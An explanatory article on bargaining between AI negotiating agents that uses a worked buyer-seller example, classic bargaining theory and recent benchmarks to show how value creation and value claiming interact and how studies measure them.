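# Joint surplus and individual share in bargaining between AI agents

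## Joint surplus, shares and outside options in one worked deal

In bargaining between AI agents, two programs exchange offers on behalf of people or organisations, called their principals. Each program runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The size of a deal is how much the two principals gain together, and its division is how much of that gain each receives. Negotiation researchers call making the total gain larger "value creation" and getting more of it for one's own side "value claiming". A principal would like its agent to do both. The agent's ability to do so depends on the structure of the bargain, the model, the instructions it receives and its training.

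Companies already use such agents to negotiate for at least one party. Walmart uses an agent from the firm Pactum to negotiate longer payment terms with thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), which relies on Pactum's website for the claim. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the AI developer's employees.

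Most of the evidence comes from simulated bargains. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation courses, each agent receives a private description of what every possible term is worth to its principal. The agents then exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, a program converts the contract into a payoff for each side. If they reach an impasse, each principal gets its outside option, which is what it has without a deal.

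### Four deals over one good

Suppose a good costs a seller $60 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer. Two other terms are negotiable. Fast delivery adds $30 to the buyer's value and costs the seller $10. A warranty adds $10 to the buyer's value and costs the seller $25. Both outside options are worth zero. The seller's agent knows the costs, the buyer's agent knows the values, and neither sees the other's figures.

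A party's surplus is what a deal gives it beyond its outside option. For the buyer this is the worth of the package minus the price, and for the seller it is the price minus the cost of the package. The joint surplus is the sum of the two. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price drops out of the sum:

joint surplus = worth to the buyer − cost to the seller − both outside options

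Delivery and warranty therefore determine the size of the joint surplus, and the price determines only how it is split. The good alone yields a surplus of $40. Fast delivery is worth $20 more than it costs, so adding it raises the surplus to $60, the most these two parties can reach. Adding the warranty as well lowers it to $45, because the warranty costs $15 more than it is worth.

| Deal | Terms | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Joint surplus | Seller's share |
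|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast, warranty | $115 | $25 | $20 | $45 | 44% |
| B | fast, no warranty | $100 | $30 | $30 | $60 | 50% |
| C | slow, no warranty | $90 | $10 | $30 | $40 | 75% |
| D | fast, no warranty | $105 | $25 | $35 | $60 | 58% |

A party's share is its surplus divided by the joint surplus. Its payoff is the amount it ends up with, here in dollars. Deals B and C give the seller the same payoff but different shares. In B the seller gets half of a large surplus, and in C it gets 75% of a small one, but it receives $30 in both. A seller who cares about money has no reason to prefer C, although ranking agents by share would put the agent that struck C far ahead.

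One agent can increase both the joint surplus and its own share without leaving the other side worse off. Suppose the seller's agent proposes moving from A to D. Dropping the warranty costs the buyer $10, which the price cut from $115 to $105 offsets. The seller saves $25 on the warranty and gives up $10 in price, so it gains $15. The joint surplus rises from $45 to $60 and the seller's share from 44% to 58%, while the buyer still has its $25.

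That last condition has to be checked separately. If the seller's agent had dropped the warranty and held the price at $115, the joint surplus would also have reached $60 and the seller's share would have risen to 75%, but the buyer would have had only $15. Of the seller's extra $25, $15 would have come from the larger joint surplus and $10 from the buyer's surplus. With fast delivery and no warranty, the seller's share exceeds its old 44% at any price above about $96.67, and the buyer does at least as well as in A at any price up to $105. Between those two prices, the seller's agent raises both the joint surplus and its share without leaving the buyer worse off than in A. Above $105, part of the seller's gain comes from the buyer.

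How a deal is judged also depends on the starting point. Deal D takes nothing from the buyer compared with A, but it is pure value claiming compared with B, because the terms and the joint surplus are the same and $5 has moved from the buyer to the seller. Researchers who credit an agent with enlarging the surplus therefore have to state what would have happened otherwise.

The same change can make both parties better off, but it cannot raise both their shares, because the two shares add up to one. Moving from A to B raises the buyer's gain from $25 to $30 and the seller's from $20 to $30, yet the buyer's share falls from 56% to 50%. Likewise, if every principal in a market switched to a better bargaining agent, the average share across both sides of all deals would still be one half. Any general improvement would have to come from larger surpluses or from deals that previously failed.

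The Pareto frontier is the set of deals from which neither party can gain without the other losing. B and D lie on it, as does any other deal with fast delivery and no warranty that both sides would accept. A and C do not, because both parties do better under B than under A, and better under D than under C.

### When the outside option is not zero

When outside options are zero, each agent's surplus equals its payoff, so the effect of outside options is hard to see. Suppose a second buyer has offered the seller a deal that would net $15. Deal D still earns the seller $35, but only $20 of this is surplus, because the seller could have earned $15 from the second buyer. The joint surplus falls to $45 and the seller's share to 44%, although the contract and the money are unchanged.

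The value of a party's outside option is its reservation value, the payoff below which it should walk away. (Negotiation textbooks call the outside option a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) If the second buyer's offer would net the seller $25, then accepting deal A, which pays $20, leaves the seller $5 worse off than refusing. Language models sometimes sign such contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested contract negotiation between language models. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but only 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides, so the agreement rate alone would overstate how well the agents negotiated.

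Better outside options also narrow the range of prices on which two parties can agree. With fast delivery and no warranty, any price between $70 and $130 gives both sides a gain when the outside options are zero. A seller that can make a $25 profit elsewhere needs at least $95. Once the two outside options together exceed $60, no price is acceptable to both parties, and impasse is the right result. Zhu and colleagues tested for this when selecting models, admitting only those that reliably walked away from a scenario in which no contract could make both parties better off. In the original example, by contrast, the parties lose $60 they could have divided if they reach an impasse.

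### One issue or several

Suppose the seller offers only slow delivery and no warranty, so the agents have only the price to negotiate. This is single-issue bargaining. Every price between $60 and $100 yields the same joint surplus of $40, and any dollar one side gains comes from the other. An agent can create value by closing a deal that would otherwise have failed, but beyond that it can only claim a larger share of the $40. Two of the PieArena scenarios, a property sale and a haggle over the price of a service, have this form.

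In multi-issue bargaining the agents settle several terms together, and some packages are worth more in total than others. The main technique for reaching a more valuable package is logrolling, in which a party gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for one it cares more about. Suppose the agents have provisionally settled on slow delivery with a warranty at $100, which gives the buyer $10 and the seller $15. The buyer's agent then offers to give up the warranty in exchange for fast delivery at the same price. The buyer loses $10 of value and gains $30, while the seller saves $25 and spends $10. The result is deal B, which gives each party $30 and raises the joint surplus from $25 to $60.

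Both parties gain from the trade because they rank the issues differently. The trade is harder to find than it looks, since each agent sees only its own side's numbers. The seller's agent knows that warranties are expensive for its principal and fast delivery is cheap, but it has to learn from the conversation which the buyer values more.

Joint surplus can also come from sources other than different priorities. In PieArena's job-offer scenarios, the recruiter and candidate disagree about salary but may want the same thing on another term, where they need only discover that they agree. In another PieArena scenario, the surplus comes from different beliefs. An inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if a regulator approves the product. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, so a large bonus costs it little in expectation. The inventor is more hopeful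 and values the same bonus highly. Shifting money from the upfront payment to the bonus can make both better off by their own estimates.

### Prompted and trained agents

There are two ways to change how an agent bargains. One is prompting, which changes a model's instructions or surroundings but not its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which entrants submitted prompts for negotiating agents. It scores each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised dominance, in an analysis that also covers warmth. Prompting also includes adding a scaffold, meaning extra steps around the model. Zhu and colleagues tested a scaffold with one component that tracks the negotiation and infers what the other side wants, and another that sets goals and tactics for each round.

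A trained agent is a model whose weights developers have updated using a reward computed from bargaining outcomes. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers, over contracts with 7 to 10 issues. When a deal closed, the seller's reward was its own utility, scaled so that the worst feasible contract scored 0 and the best scored 1. When no deal closed, the reward was −0.3. The seller lost a little reward for malformed messages and for prolonging the talks. The training procedure compared the rewards from many negotiations and adjusted the weights to make the messages that led to higher rewards more likely. In the evaluation, the trained seller and its untrained base differed only in their weights.

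A reward of this kind depends only on the seller's payoff, so a seller can raise it by increasing the joint surplus, by taking a larger share of it, or both. In the example, the reward would be the same for B and C, because the seller earns $30 in both, and higher for D. The penalty for impasse, −0.3, is below the score of even the worst contract, so the sellers in this study had no outside option worth choosing over a deal.

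Anyone with access to a model can prompt it, but training it requires access to its weights, computing power and opponents to practise against.

Both methods start with an off-the-shelf model that has already been trained as a general assistant. Developers teach models to follow instructions and then commonly tune them on human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that this produces a pleasant assistant but a poor delegate, which may disclose its principal's private information without being asked and give up a position at the first sign of resistance. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) likewise attributes excessive concessions to tuning for politeness and cooperation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) is more careful. It treats sycophancy, the tendency to go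 along with whatever the other party believes or prefers, as one possible explanation for early concessions, alongside failures of reasoning. This caution seems right, since showing that assistants concede early does not show which part of their training is responsible.

Firmer evidence supports the broader point that training a model for another purpose can change how it bargains. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after further training on 8,000 persuasion dialogues, the sort of data a team might use to build a fundraising assistant. This training included no reward for bargaining. In the test, one agent holds a sum of money and the other tries to get it. As the holder, the original model gave away 12.4% of the money on average, and the retrained one gave away 83.5%, more than a quarter of it in the first turn. The assistant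 was the persuader in all of the training dialogues, so the model had seen almost no examples of anyone refusing a request.

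## When enlarging the surplus and claiming more of it conflict

Enlarging the joint surplus and claiming a larger share of it conflict mainly when each side has private information. If both sides know everything and can pay each other money, economic theory gives no reason for the two aims to conflict.

### Full information and money

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a bargain if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set out conditions that a sensible outcome should meet. The parties do not settle on a deal if another one would make both better off. If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. If some deals that they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same. The scale on which each party's utility (a number for how much it values an outcome) is expressed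 makes no difference. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to pick the deal with the highest value of

(buyer's payoff − buyer's outside option) × (seller's payoff − seller's outside option)

In the four-deal example, this product is 500 for A, 900 for B, 300 for C and 875 for D. Deal B also has a larger product than any deal outside the table. If the joint surplus is J and the seller receives s of it, the product is s × (J − s). For a given J, the product is largest when s is half of J, and this maximum, J²/4, grows with J. The parties therefore choose the package with the largest joint surplus and split it equally, which is deal B.

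Outside options affect only the price. If the seller can earn $15 elsewhere, the package stays the same, but the price rises from $100 to $107.50. Each side then receives half of the remaining $45.

This separation depends on money. Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack can only barter. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so giving it to Jack lowers the total gain by 1 but raises his gain by 1. If the units were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9. Without money or something like it, parties may have to give up some joint surplus to change the division, even with full information.

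The equal split follows from Nash's assumption of equal skill. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different conditions, but both split the gains equally when money can move freely between the parties. To represent unequal skill, one can weight the two factors in Nash's product differently. The seller's share can then be anything between 0 and 1, but it is always a share of the same $60. A more skilful agent gets a better price and has no reason to accept a worse package.

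### Why both sides shade their offers

Bargains often fail in practice, although in simple models with full information the parties agree at once on an efficient deal. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this contrast and give private information as a leading explanation of delay and failure.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers for one good. The buyer knows the good's value to it, v, and the seller knows its own cost, c. In the standard case, each thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for $100. The buyer submits a bid, b, and the seller submits an ask, a. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

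An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. To find one, suppose the seller's asks lie evenly over a range that starts at L. A buyer who raises its bid slightly wins a few extra trades, each worth v − b to it. It also pays more in every trade it would have made anyway. Because the price is the midpoint, it pays half of the increase, and the number of such trades is proportional to b − L. The best bid balances the gain against the cost:

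v − b = (b − L)/2, so b = (2/3)v + L/3

The same reasoning applies to the seller. If the highest bid is H, its best ask is a = (2/3)c + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Solving these gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and therefore

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

Every buyer with a chance of trading bids less than the good is worth to them, and every seller with a chance of trading asks more than their cost. The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. If one unit is $100, a buyer with a value of $80 bids $61.67. A seller with a cost of $30 asks $45, and they trade at $53.33. A seller with a cost of $60 asks $65, so the trade fails, although it would have created a surplus of $20.

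To find the total loss, let g be the gap v − c, which has probability density 1 − g when positive. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average joint surplus would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only trades with a gap of at least 1/4 gives 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. This share is high even though about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, because the failed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

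Each side shades its offer because doing so raises its own gain. If both made honest offers, each would gain $8.33 on average. If only the buyer switches to the equilibrium bid, without ever bidding above its value, its average gain rises to $10.68 and the seller's falls to $5.21. The joint surplus drops by about 5%, while the buyer's share of it rises from 50% to 67%. But the seller can then raise its own gain by shading too, which leaves each side with $7.03. They again split the joint surplus equally, but it is 16% smaller than it would be with honest offers.

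### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

A different procedure might seem able to avoid this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can avoid it entirely. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and a single indivisible good, under the following conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the good but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
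- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk neutral, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them with or without the good.
- Either side can refuse to take part once it knows its own value.
- No third party puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

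The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every bargaining procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could privately ask each party for its value and then carry out the outcome their strategies would have produced. If either party could gain by lying to the mediator, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider mediators to whom both parties want to report honestly.

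A buyer has reason to report its value honestly only if it gains at least as much as it would by lying. A buyer with a value of $51 could report $50 and receive what a $50 buyer receives, plus an extra dollar whenever it traded, so honest reporting has to pay it at least that much. In the uniform case, adding up these amounts over all values shows that the buyer must gain at least $16.67 on average if every worthwhile trade is to happen, and the same is true of the seller. The trades produce only $16.67 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

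For uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game yields a larger average surplus than the 84% achieved in the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game.

The result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a counterexample in which the seller's cost is equally likely to be $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the seller's cost is below some figure and the buyer's value is above it. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption about money and found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility does not respond too strongly to their private information. In a later version, they add that large enough risk aversion or wealth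 effects also make it possible.

The theorem also does not set a ceiling for contracts with several terms, such as price, delivery and warranty, so the 84% figure does not apply to them. In these negotiations, the parties have private priorities among the terms as well as private valuations of the whole deal, and economists treat this as a separate problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two agents who bargain over two assets, each with private information in three dimensions, and they describe even this case as a minimal departure from bargaining over one good.

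Another limitation is that real bargainers may not play the best equilibrium. The sealed-offer game has infinitely many equilibria, and according to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), their efficiency ranges from the best attainable down to zero. But people seem to end up near the linear equilibrium. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains and broadly followed the linear strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also found good agreement with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution over 50 rounds of bargaining.

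Bargainers who are new to a game may not play an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) considers traders who reason only one or two steps ahead. A one-step trader responds as if the other side's offers were random, which makes it too optimistic about them, so it shades too much. With uniform values, two such traders agree only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, and they lose half of the possible gains. Two-step traders expect the other side to be aggressive, so they shade less and achieve a larger joint surplus than in the linear equilibrium. Language models may not play equilibrium strategies either, so their joint surplus could fall below the theoretical ceiling or exceed it. Exceeding it requires offers that a more calculating opponent could exploit.

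### The negotiator's dilemma

Agents need to learn each other's priorities before they can logroll, but an agent that discloses its own can be exploited. Suppose the buyer's agent reveals that fast delivery is worth $30 to its principal and the warranty only $10. The seller's agent now knows which package to offer, but it can also pretend that fast delivery is expensive to provide and demand a high price for it. David Lax and James Sebenius named this tension between creating and claiming value the negotiator's dilemma in 1986.

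The running example becomes a game if each agent chooses whether to disclose what the terms are worth to its principal. Suppose that if both disclose, they reach deal B. If neither does, they overlook fast delivery and trade the basic good at $80. If only one discloses, the other finds the best package and uses that information to take $45 of the $60 surplus.

| | Seller discloses | Seller withholds |
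|---|---|---|
| **Buyer discloses** | buyer $30, seller $30 | buyer $15, seller $45 |
| **Buyer withholds** | buyer $45, seller $15 | buyer $20, seller $20 |

An agent earns more by withholding, whatever the other side does. It earns $45 instead of $30 against an agent that discloses, and $20 instead of $15 against one that withholds. But if both withhold, each earns $20, when each would have earned $30 if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

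If one agent withholds while the other discloses, the joint surplus is $60, compared with $40 when both withhold. The withholding agent's share also rises, from 50% to 75%. But the other agent gets $15 instead of $20, so $5 of the withholding agent's gain is a transfer.

The game would be different if mutual withholding led to impasse. Both agents would then get nothing, so an agent whose partner withholds would do better to disclose and get $15 than to withhold too. A tough agent would do well against partners that give way and badly against other tough agents.

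Disclosure is also less all-or-nothing than the table suggests. An agent can reveal one priority and wait to see whether the other side reciprocates. It can also say that delivery matters more than the warranty without revealing its reservation value, the highest price its principal would pay. Much of the skill in multi-issue bargaining lies in revealing enough about priorities to help the other side find a better package, while withholding the reservation value so that the other side doesn't learn how far it can push the price.

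Deception worsens the conflict, because an agent cannot trust the other side's signals. *On creating and claiming value in negotiation* (Bac, 2001) models parties who can make misleading offers to claim value. In the early rounds, they may reject every proposal without examining it, and they work harder on a better deal as the deadline approaches. An agent with only a few rounds might run out of time before finding one.

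### When a larger share pays

The cost of claiming can show up as fewer deals or as worse ones. With outside options of zero, both enter an agent's average payoff per negotiation:

average payoff = deal rate × joint surplus per deal × share

Suppose an agent closes 90% of its negotiations, the average deal has a joint surplus of $60, and the agent receives half of it. Its average payoff per negotiation is 0.9 × $60 × 0.5 = $27. A tougher version of the agent receives 60% of the surplus. If it closes only 75% of its negotiations, with the same surplus per deal, it still earns $27. It also earns $27 if it keeps closing 90% but the average surplus falls to $50. If the deal rate falls to 80% and the average surplus to $55, it earns only $26.40, although either decline alone would have left it with more than $27.

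In general, raising the share from an old value to a new one pays only if deal rate times surplus falls by less than

1 − (old share ÷ new share)

An agent that raises its share from 50% to 60% breaks even if the joint surplus shrinks by one sixth, or about 16.7%. The break-even loss is one seventh for an increase from 60% to 70%, and one ninth for an increase from 80% to 90%. The higher the agent's initial share, the smaller the break-even loss for a gain of ten percentage points.

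The principal on the other side does much worse. When the tougher agent breaks even at a deal rate of 75%, that principal's average payoff falls from $27 to $18, so the two principals together lose $9 per negotiation.

The formula can give the wrong answer when deals differ in size. Suppose an agent gets half of a $60 surplus in one deal and 90% of a $20 surplus in another. Its average share is 70% and the average joint surplus is $40, so the formula gives average earnings of $28. But the agent earned $30 and $18, an average of $24. The formula gives the right answer if the share is calculated from the totals, as $48 out of $80, or 60%. Averaging the percentages overstates the success of agents that claim their largest shares in small deals.

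### Concern for the other side in human negotiations

Dual concern theory, which the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin set out in 1986, treats firmness and cooperation as separate dimensions, whereas the two-by-two game makes them look like opposites. A negotiator may care a lot or a little about its own outcome, and a lot or a little about the other side's. A negotiator that cares only about the other side's outcome tends to yield, and one that cares only about its own tends to fight over the existing terms. One that cares about both looks for a deal that satisfies both sides.

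The running example shows why firmness might help. If the buyer and seller each refuse to accept less than $25, they cannot settle for the basic good, because its surplus is only $40. If they also care about each other's outcome, they have a reason to keep looking until they find fast delivery. Two easygoing negotiators might split the $40 and stop. But if each insisted on $35, even the best package could not satisfy both, and they would reach an impasse.

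*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies to test dual concern theory against Morton Deutsch's older theory of cooperation and competition. Deutsch's theory predicts that a cooperative motive improves joint outcomes by itself, while dual concern theory predicts that it does so only when negotiators also resist yielding. The meta-analysis compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic ones, who care about their own. It grouped studies by whether resistance to yielding was high, low or unknown. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, but only where resistance was high or unknown, which favours dual concern theory.

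The "unknown" group weakens the test, because studies that did not establish how firm their negotiators were cannot show that firmness was necessary. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon also found that results varied with whether a study was published, whether participants came from a class exercise or a participant pool, and how researchers treated pairs that reached no agreement. If researchers leave out those pairs, the results for firm negotiators do not reflect the deals they failed to close.

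Another limitation is that the meta-analysis measured joint outcomes, which do not directly show how much each negotiator gains. When both members of a pair have the same motive, each receives half the joint outcome on average, so a higher joint outcome means a higher average payoff for each. This does not show that a prosocial negotiator would do well against an egoistic one. The evidence supports combining firmness with concern for the other side, most strongly as a way to increase the size of the deal.

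Research on the negotiation process suggests that information exchange explains part of the effect. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that cooperative pairs reached settlement by exchanging information, while individualistic pairs shared little. Exchanging information was associated with a more accurate view of the other side only among cooperative pairs. It also helped more on issues that allowed a trade-off than on issues where both sides wanted the same thing. Outcomes on the latter depended largely on first offers. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared prosocial, self-interested and mixed pairs in a simulated employment negotiation. All three types of pair, including self-interested ones, could reach high joint gains by sharing more about their priorities and contending less.

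De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert tested whether the ability to punish the other side reduces trust and information exchange among cooperative negotiators, and describe its effects as disruptive (*Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*). In a review of the field, De Dreu (2014) concludes that power differences and pressure from the people a negotiator represents often block value creation. An agent acting for a demanding principal may face the same pressure.

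Negotiators can also make progress without much trust. In a meta-analysis, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) found that frequent multi-issue offers, which propose terms on several issues at once, predict joint gains even after controlling for information sharing. In a sample of senior managers, those with low trust made these offers more often than those with high trust. The offers worked best for negotiators who considered the issues together instead of one at a time.

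In the running example, the seller's agent could propose slow delivery at $90, fast delivery at $100, and fast delivery with a warranty at $125. The seller would gain $30 from each. The buyer would gain $10, $30 and $15, so its agent would choose fast delivery at $100. That choice identifies the best package without either agent stating its principal's reservation value, though the price differences reveal something about the seller's costs. The seller could also add $10 to every price. The buyer would still prefer fast delivery without a warranty, and the seller would receive $40 of the $60 surplus, or 67%. Some buyers would refuse the higher price, but by the break-even rule the seller still earns more overall if it loses fewer than a quarter of its deals.

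## How negotiation studies measure value creation and value claiming

Researchers can score the same negotiations in several ways, and the choice of measure often changes which agent appears to have done better. The table shows the main measures for the four deals between the buyer and the seller, assuming outside options of zero.

| Deal | Buyer's and seller's surplus | Efficiency | Seller's share | Seller's surplus ÷ $60 | Distance to Pareto frontier | Distance to Nash solution | Normalised Nash product |
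|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25, $20 | 75% | 44% | 33% | $10.6 | $11.2 | 0.56 |
| B | $30, $30 | 100% | 50% | 50% | $0 | $0 | 1.00 |
| C | $10, $30 | 67% | 75% | 50% | $14.1 | $20.0 | 0.33 |
| D | $25, $35 | 100% | 58% | 58% | $0 | $7.1 | 0.97 |

Deal C is the seller's best result by share, D by money earned, and B by closeness to the Nash solution.

### Joint surplus, share and own payoff

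Joint surplus is the most direct measure of value creation. To compare scenarios of different sizes, researchers turn it into a proportion:

efficiency = joint surplus reached ÷ largest possible joint surplus

Researchers can calculate efficiency only if they know what every contract is worth to both sides, which is easy in a simulation but rare in real negotiations. They also need a baseline to interpret the figure. In the running example, two agents that never discuss delivery or warranty still reach 67%, because the good alone yields $40 of the possible $60. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate one of their job-offer scenarios, and the pairs averaged 87%. That average is a human standard for the models, but it doesn't show how efficient a pair would be without trading across issues.

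A side's share of the joint surplus measures value claiming, but this measure fails in two situations. After an impasse, both sides' surpluses are zero, so the share is undefined. And if one side signs a contract worse than its outside option, the other side's share exceeds 100%. For example, if a buyer loses $5 and the seller gains $20, the joint surplus is $15 and the seller's share is 133%.

A party's own payoff matters most to its principal, but it does not reveal where a gain came from. Raw payoffs also vary with the size of the scenario, so researchers rescale them. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, present AgenticPay, a benchmark in which agents negotiate purchases, food deliveries, rides and apartment rentals. They divide each party's surplus by the largest possible joint surplus. The result combines creation and claiming:

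own surplus ÷ largest possible joint surplus = efficiency × share

In deal A, the seller's 33% is 75% × 44%.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, use a different scale for simulated car purchases with ten terms:

normalised payoff = (payoff − reservation value) ÷ (payoff from the party's ideal contract − reservation value)

Each reservation value is set at the payoff from the worst feasible contract, so almost any contract counts as a gain. An agent can therefore get a positive score without doing better than it would have under a realistic alternative.

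Human studies show why researchers need to measure value creation and value claiming separately. In *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes* (1990), Weingart, Thompson and colleagues found that sharing information appeared to make agreements more efficient. The amount of information provided did not affect the proportion each party claimed, so recording only shares would have missed the apparent gain in efficiency.

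### Deal rate and impasses

The deal rate is the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations. Impasse is the right result in scenarios where no contract could benefit both sides, so researchers should report those scenarios separately.

Leaving impasses out of the other measures can reverse a result. Suppose every negotiation could yield a joint surplus of $60. A tough agent closes 6 of 10 negotiations and takes 60% of the surplus each time, while a milder agent closes all 10 and takes 50%. The tough agent earns $36 per deal and the milder one $30, so the tough agent appears to do 20% better. But it averages only 0.6 × $36 = $21.60 per negotiation, which is 28% less than the milder agent's $30.

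Whether a study counts impasses also affects its measure of value creation. The joint surplus is $60 per deal for both agents, but the tough agent's average per negotiation, including impasses, is only $36. Dropping impasses would make it seem that toughness raised the agent's share without reducing the joint surplus.

Excluding impasses from the average can make an agent appear to create value. Suppose half of the scenarios offer a surplus of $20 and half offer $100. An agent that closes all of them averages $60 per deal. If it becomes so demanding that it loses every small deal, its average rises to $100 per deal, although the surplus in each remaining deal is unchanged.

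An impasse should enter the averages as a surplus of zero, but each party's payoff should be recorded as the value of its outside option. A seller that walks away to a $15 profit elsewhere has a payoff of $15. Averages of shares need a separate rule, because an impasse has no surplus to share. In Zhu and colleagues' contests between different models, deal rates ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%, so about a fifth of negotiations produced no surplus for the model with the lowest rate.

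### Distance to the frontier and to the Nash solution

Distance to the Pareto frontier measures how much surplus the parties left unused. In the running example, the frontier is the line on which the two surpluses add up to $60, and the distance is ($60 − joint surplus) ÷ √2. Some researchers check only whether a deal is on the frontier. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine that check with a test for envy-freeness, meaning that neither party would prefer what the other received. Envy-freeness is better suited to agents dividing items than to a buyer and a seller.

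A deal that gives the seller $59 and the buyer $1 is on the frontier, so its distance to the frontier is zero. Distance to the Nash solution takes the division into account, but it treats one division as ideal. Deal D is $7.1 away from the Nash solution only because the seller got a better price than in B. A researcher who used this distance to judge the seller's agent would mark it down for getting that better price.

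Liu and colleagues use a normalised version of Nash's product, 4 × (buyer's surplus ÷ largest joint surplus) × (seller's surplus ÷ largest joint surplus), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when the parties split the largest possible surplus equally. In their results, agreements close to the frontier often split the surplus unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier in 21.2% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. When Liu and colleagues also required a reasonably even split, in which the smaller share on the frontier is at least about 28%, the two models were nearly level, at 8.5% and 8.1%.

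### Rounds and delay

Researchers often report the number of rounds, but a short negotiation is ambiguous. The agents may have found the best package quickly, or one may have given in. If delay costs the principals something, researchers can discount later deals. For a valid deal in round t, Liu and colleagues' main score is

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × normalised Nash product)

A valid deal in the first round scores at least 20 points, even if one side gains nothing from it. A negotiation that fails after the maximum of 20 rounds scores about −2.6.

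The choice of discount can determine which agent looks better. Settling for deal A in round 1 scores 64. At a discount of 1% per round, agents that hold out for deal B until round 20 score higher, at 83. At 10% per round, they would score only 59 even if they reached B in round 6, less than if they had settled for A immediately. For programs that exchange a message in seconds, a steep discount is justified only if something in the setting makes delay harmful, such as food getting cold.

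### The dispute over measuring joint outcomes

Psychologists and management researchers debated these measures long before language models. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, examined impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as outcome measures for negotiation experiments. The obvious alternative is to add up the two sides' payoffs, but this requires measuring both in the same unit.

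Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, swap services without money, and each rates the possible deals in points. Both have outside options of zero.

| | Alder | Birch | Sum | Product | Sum if Birch's scale is halved | Product if Birch's scale is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal E | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Deal F | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 7 | 12 |

F has the higher sum on the original scale, but E has the higher sum once Birch's points are halved, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halving the points also lowers Birch's share of F from 60% to 43%. F has the higher product on both scales, because halving one side's points halves every product.

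The product depends on where each scale starts. If Alder could get 3 points elsewhere, the products of the surpluses would be 9 for E and 6 for F, and E would rank higher. That reversal is legitimate because Alder's bargaining position has changed, but an error about the outside options can also reverse the ranking.

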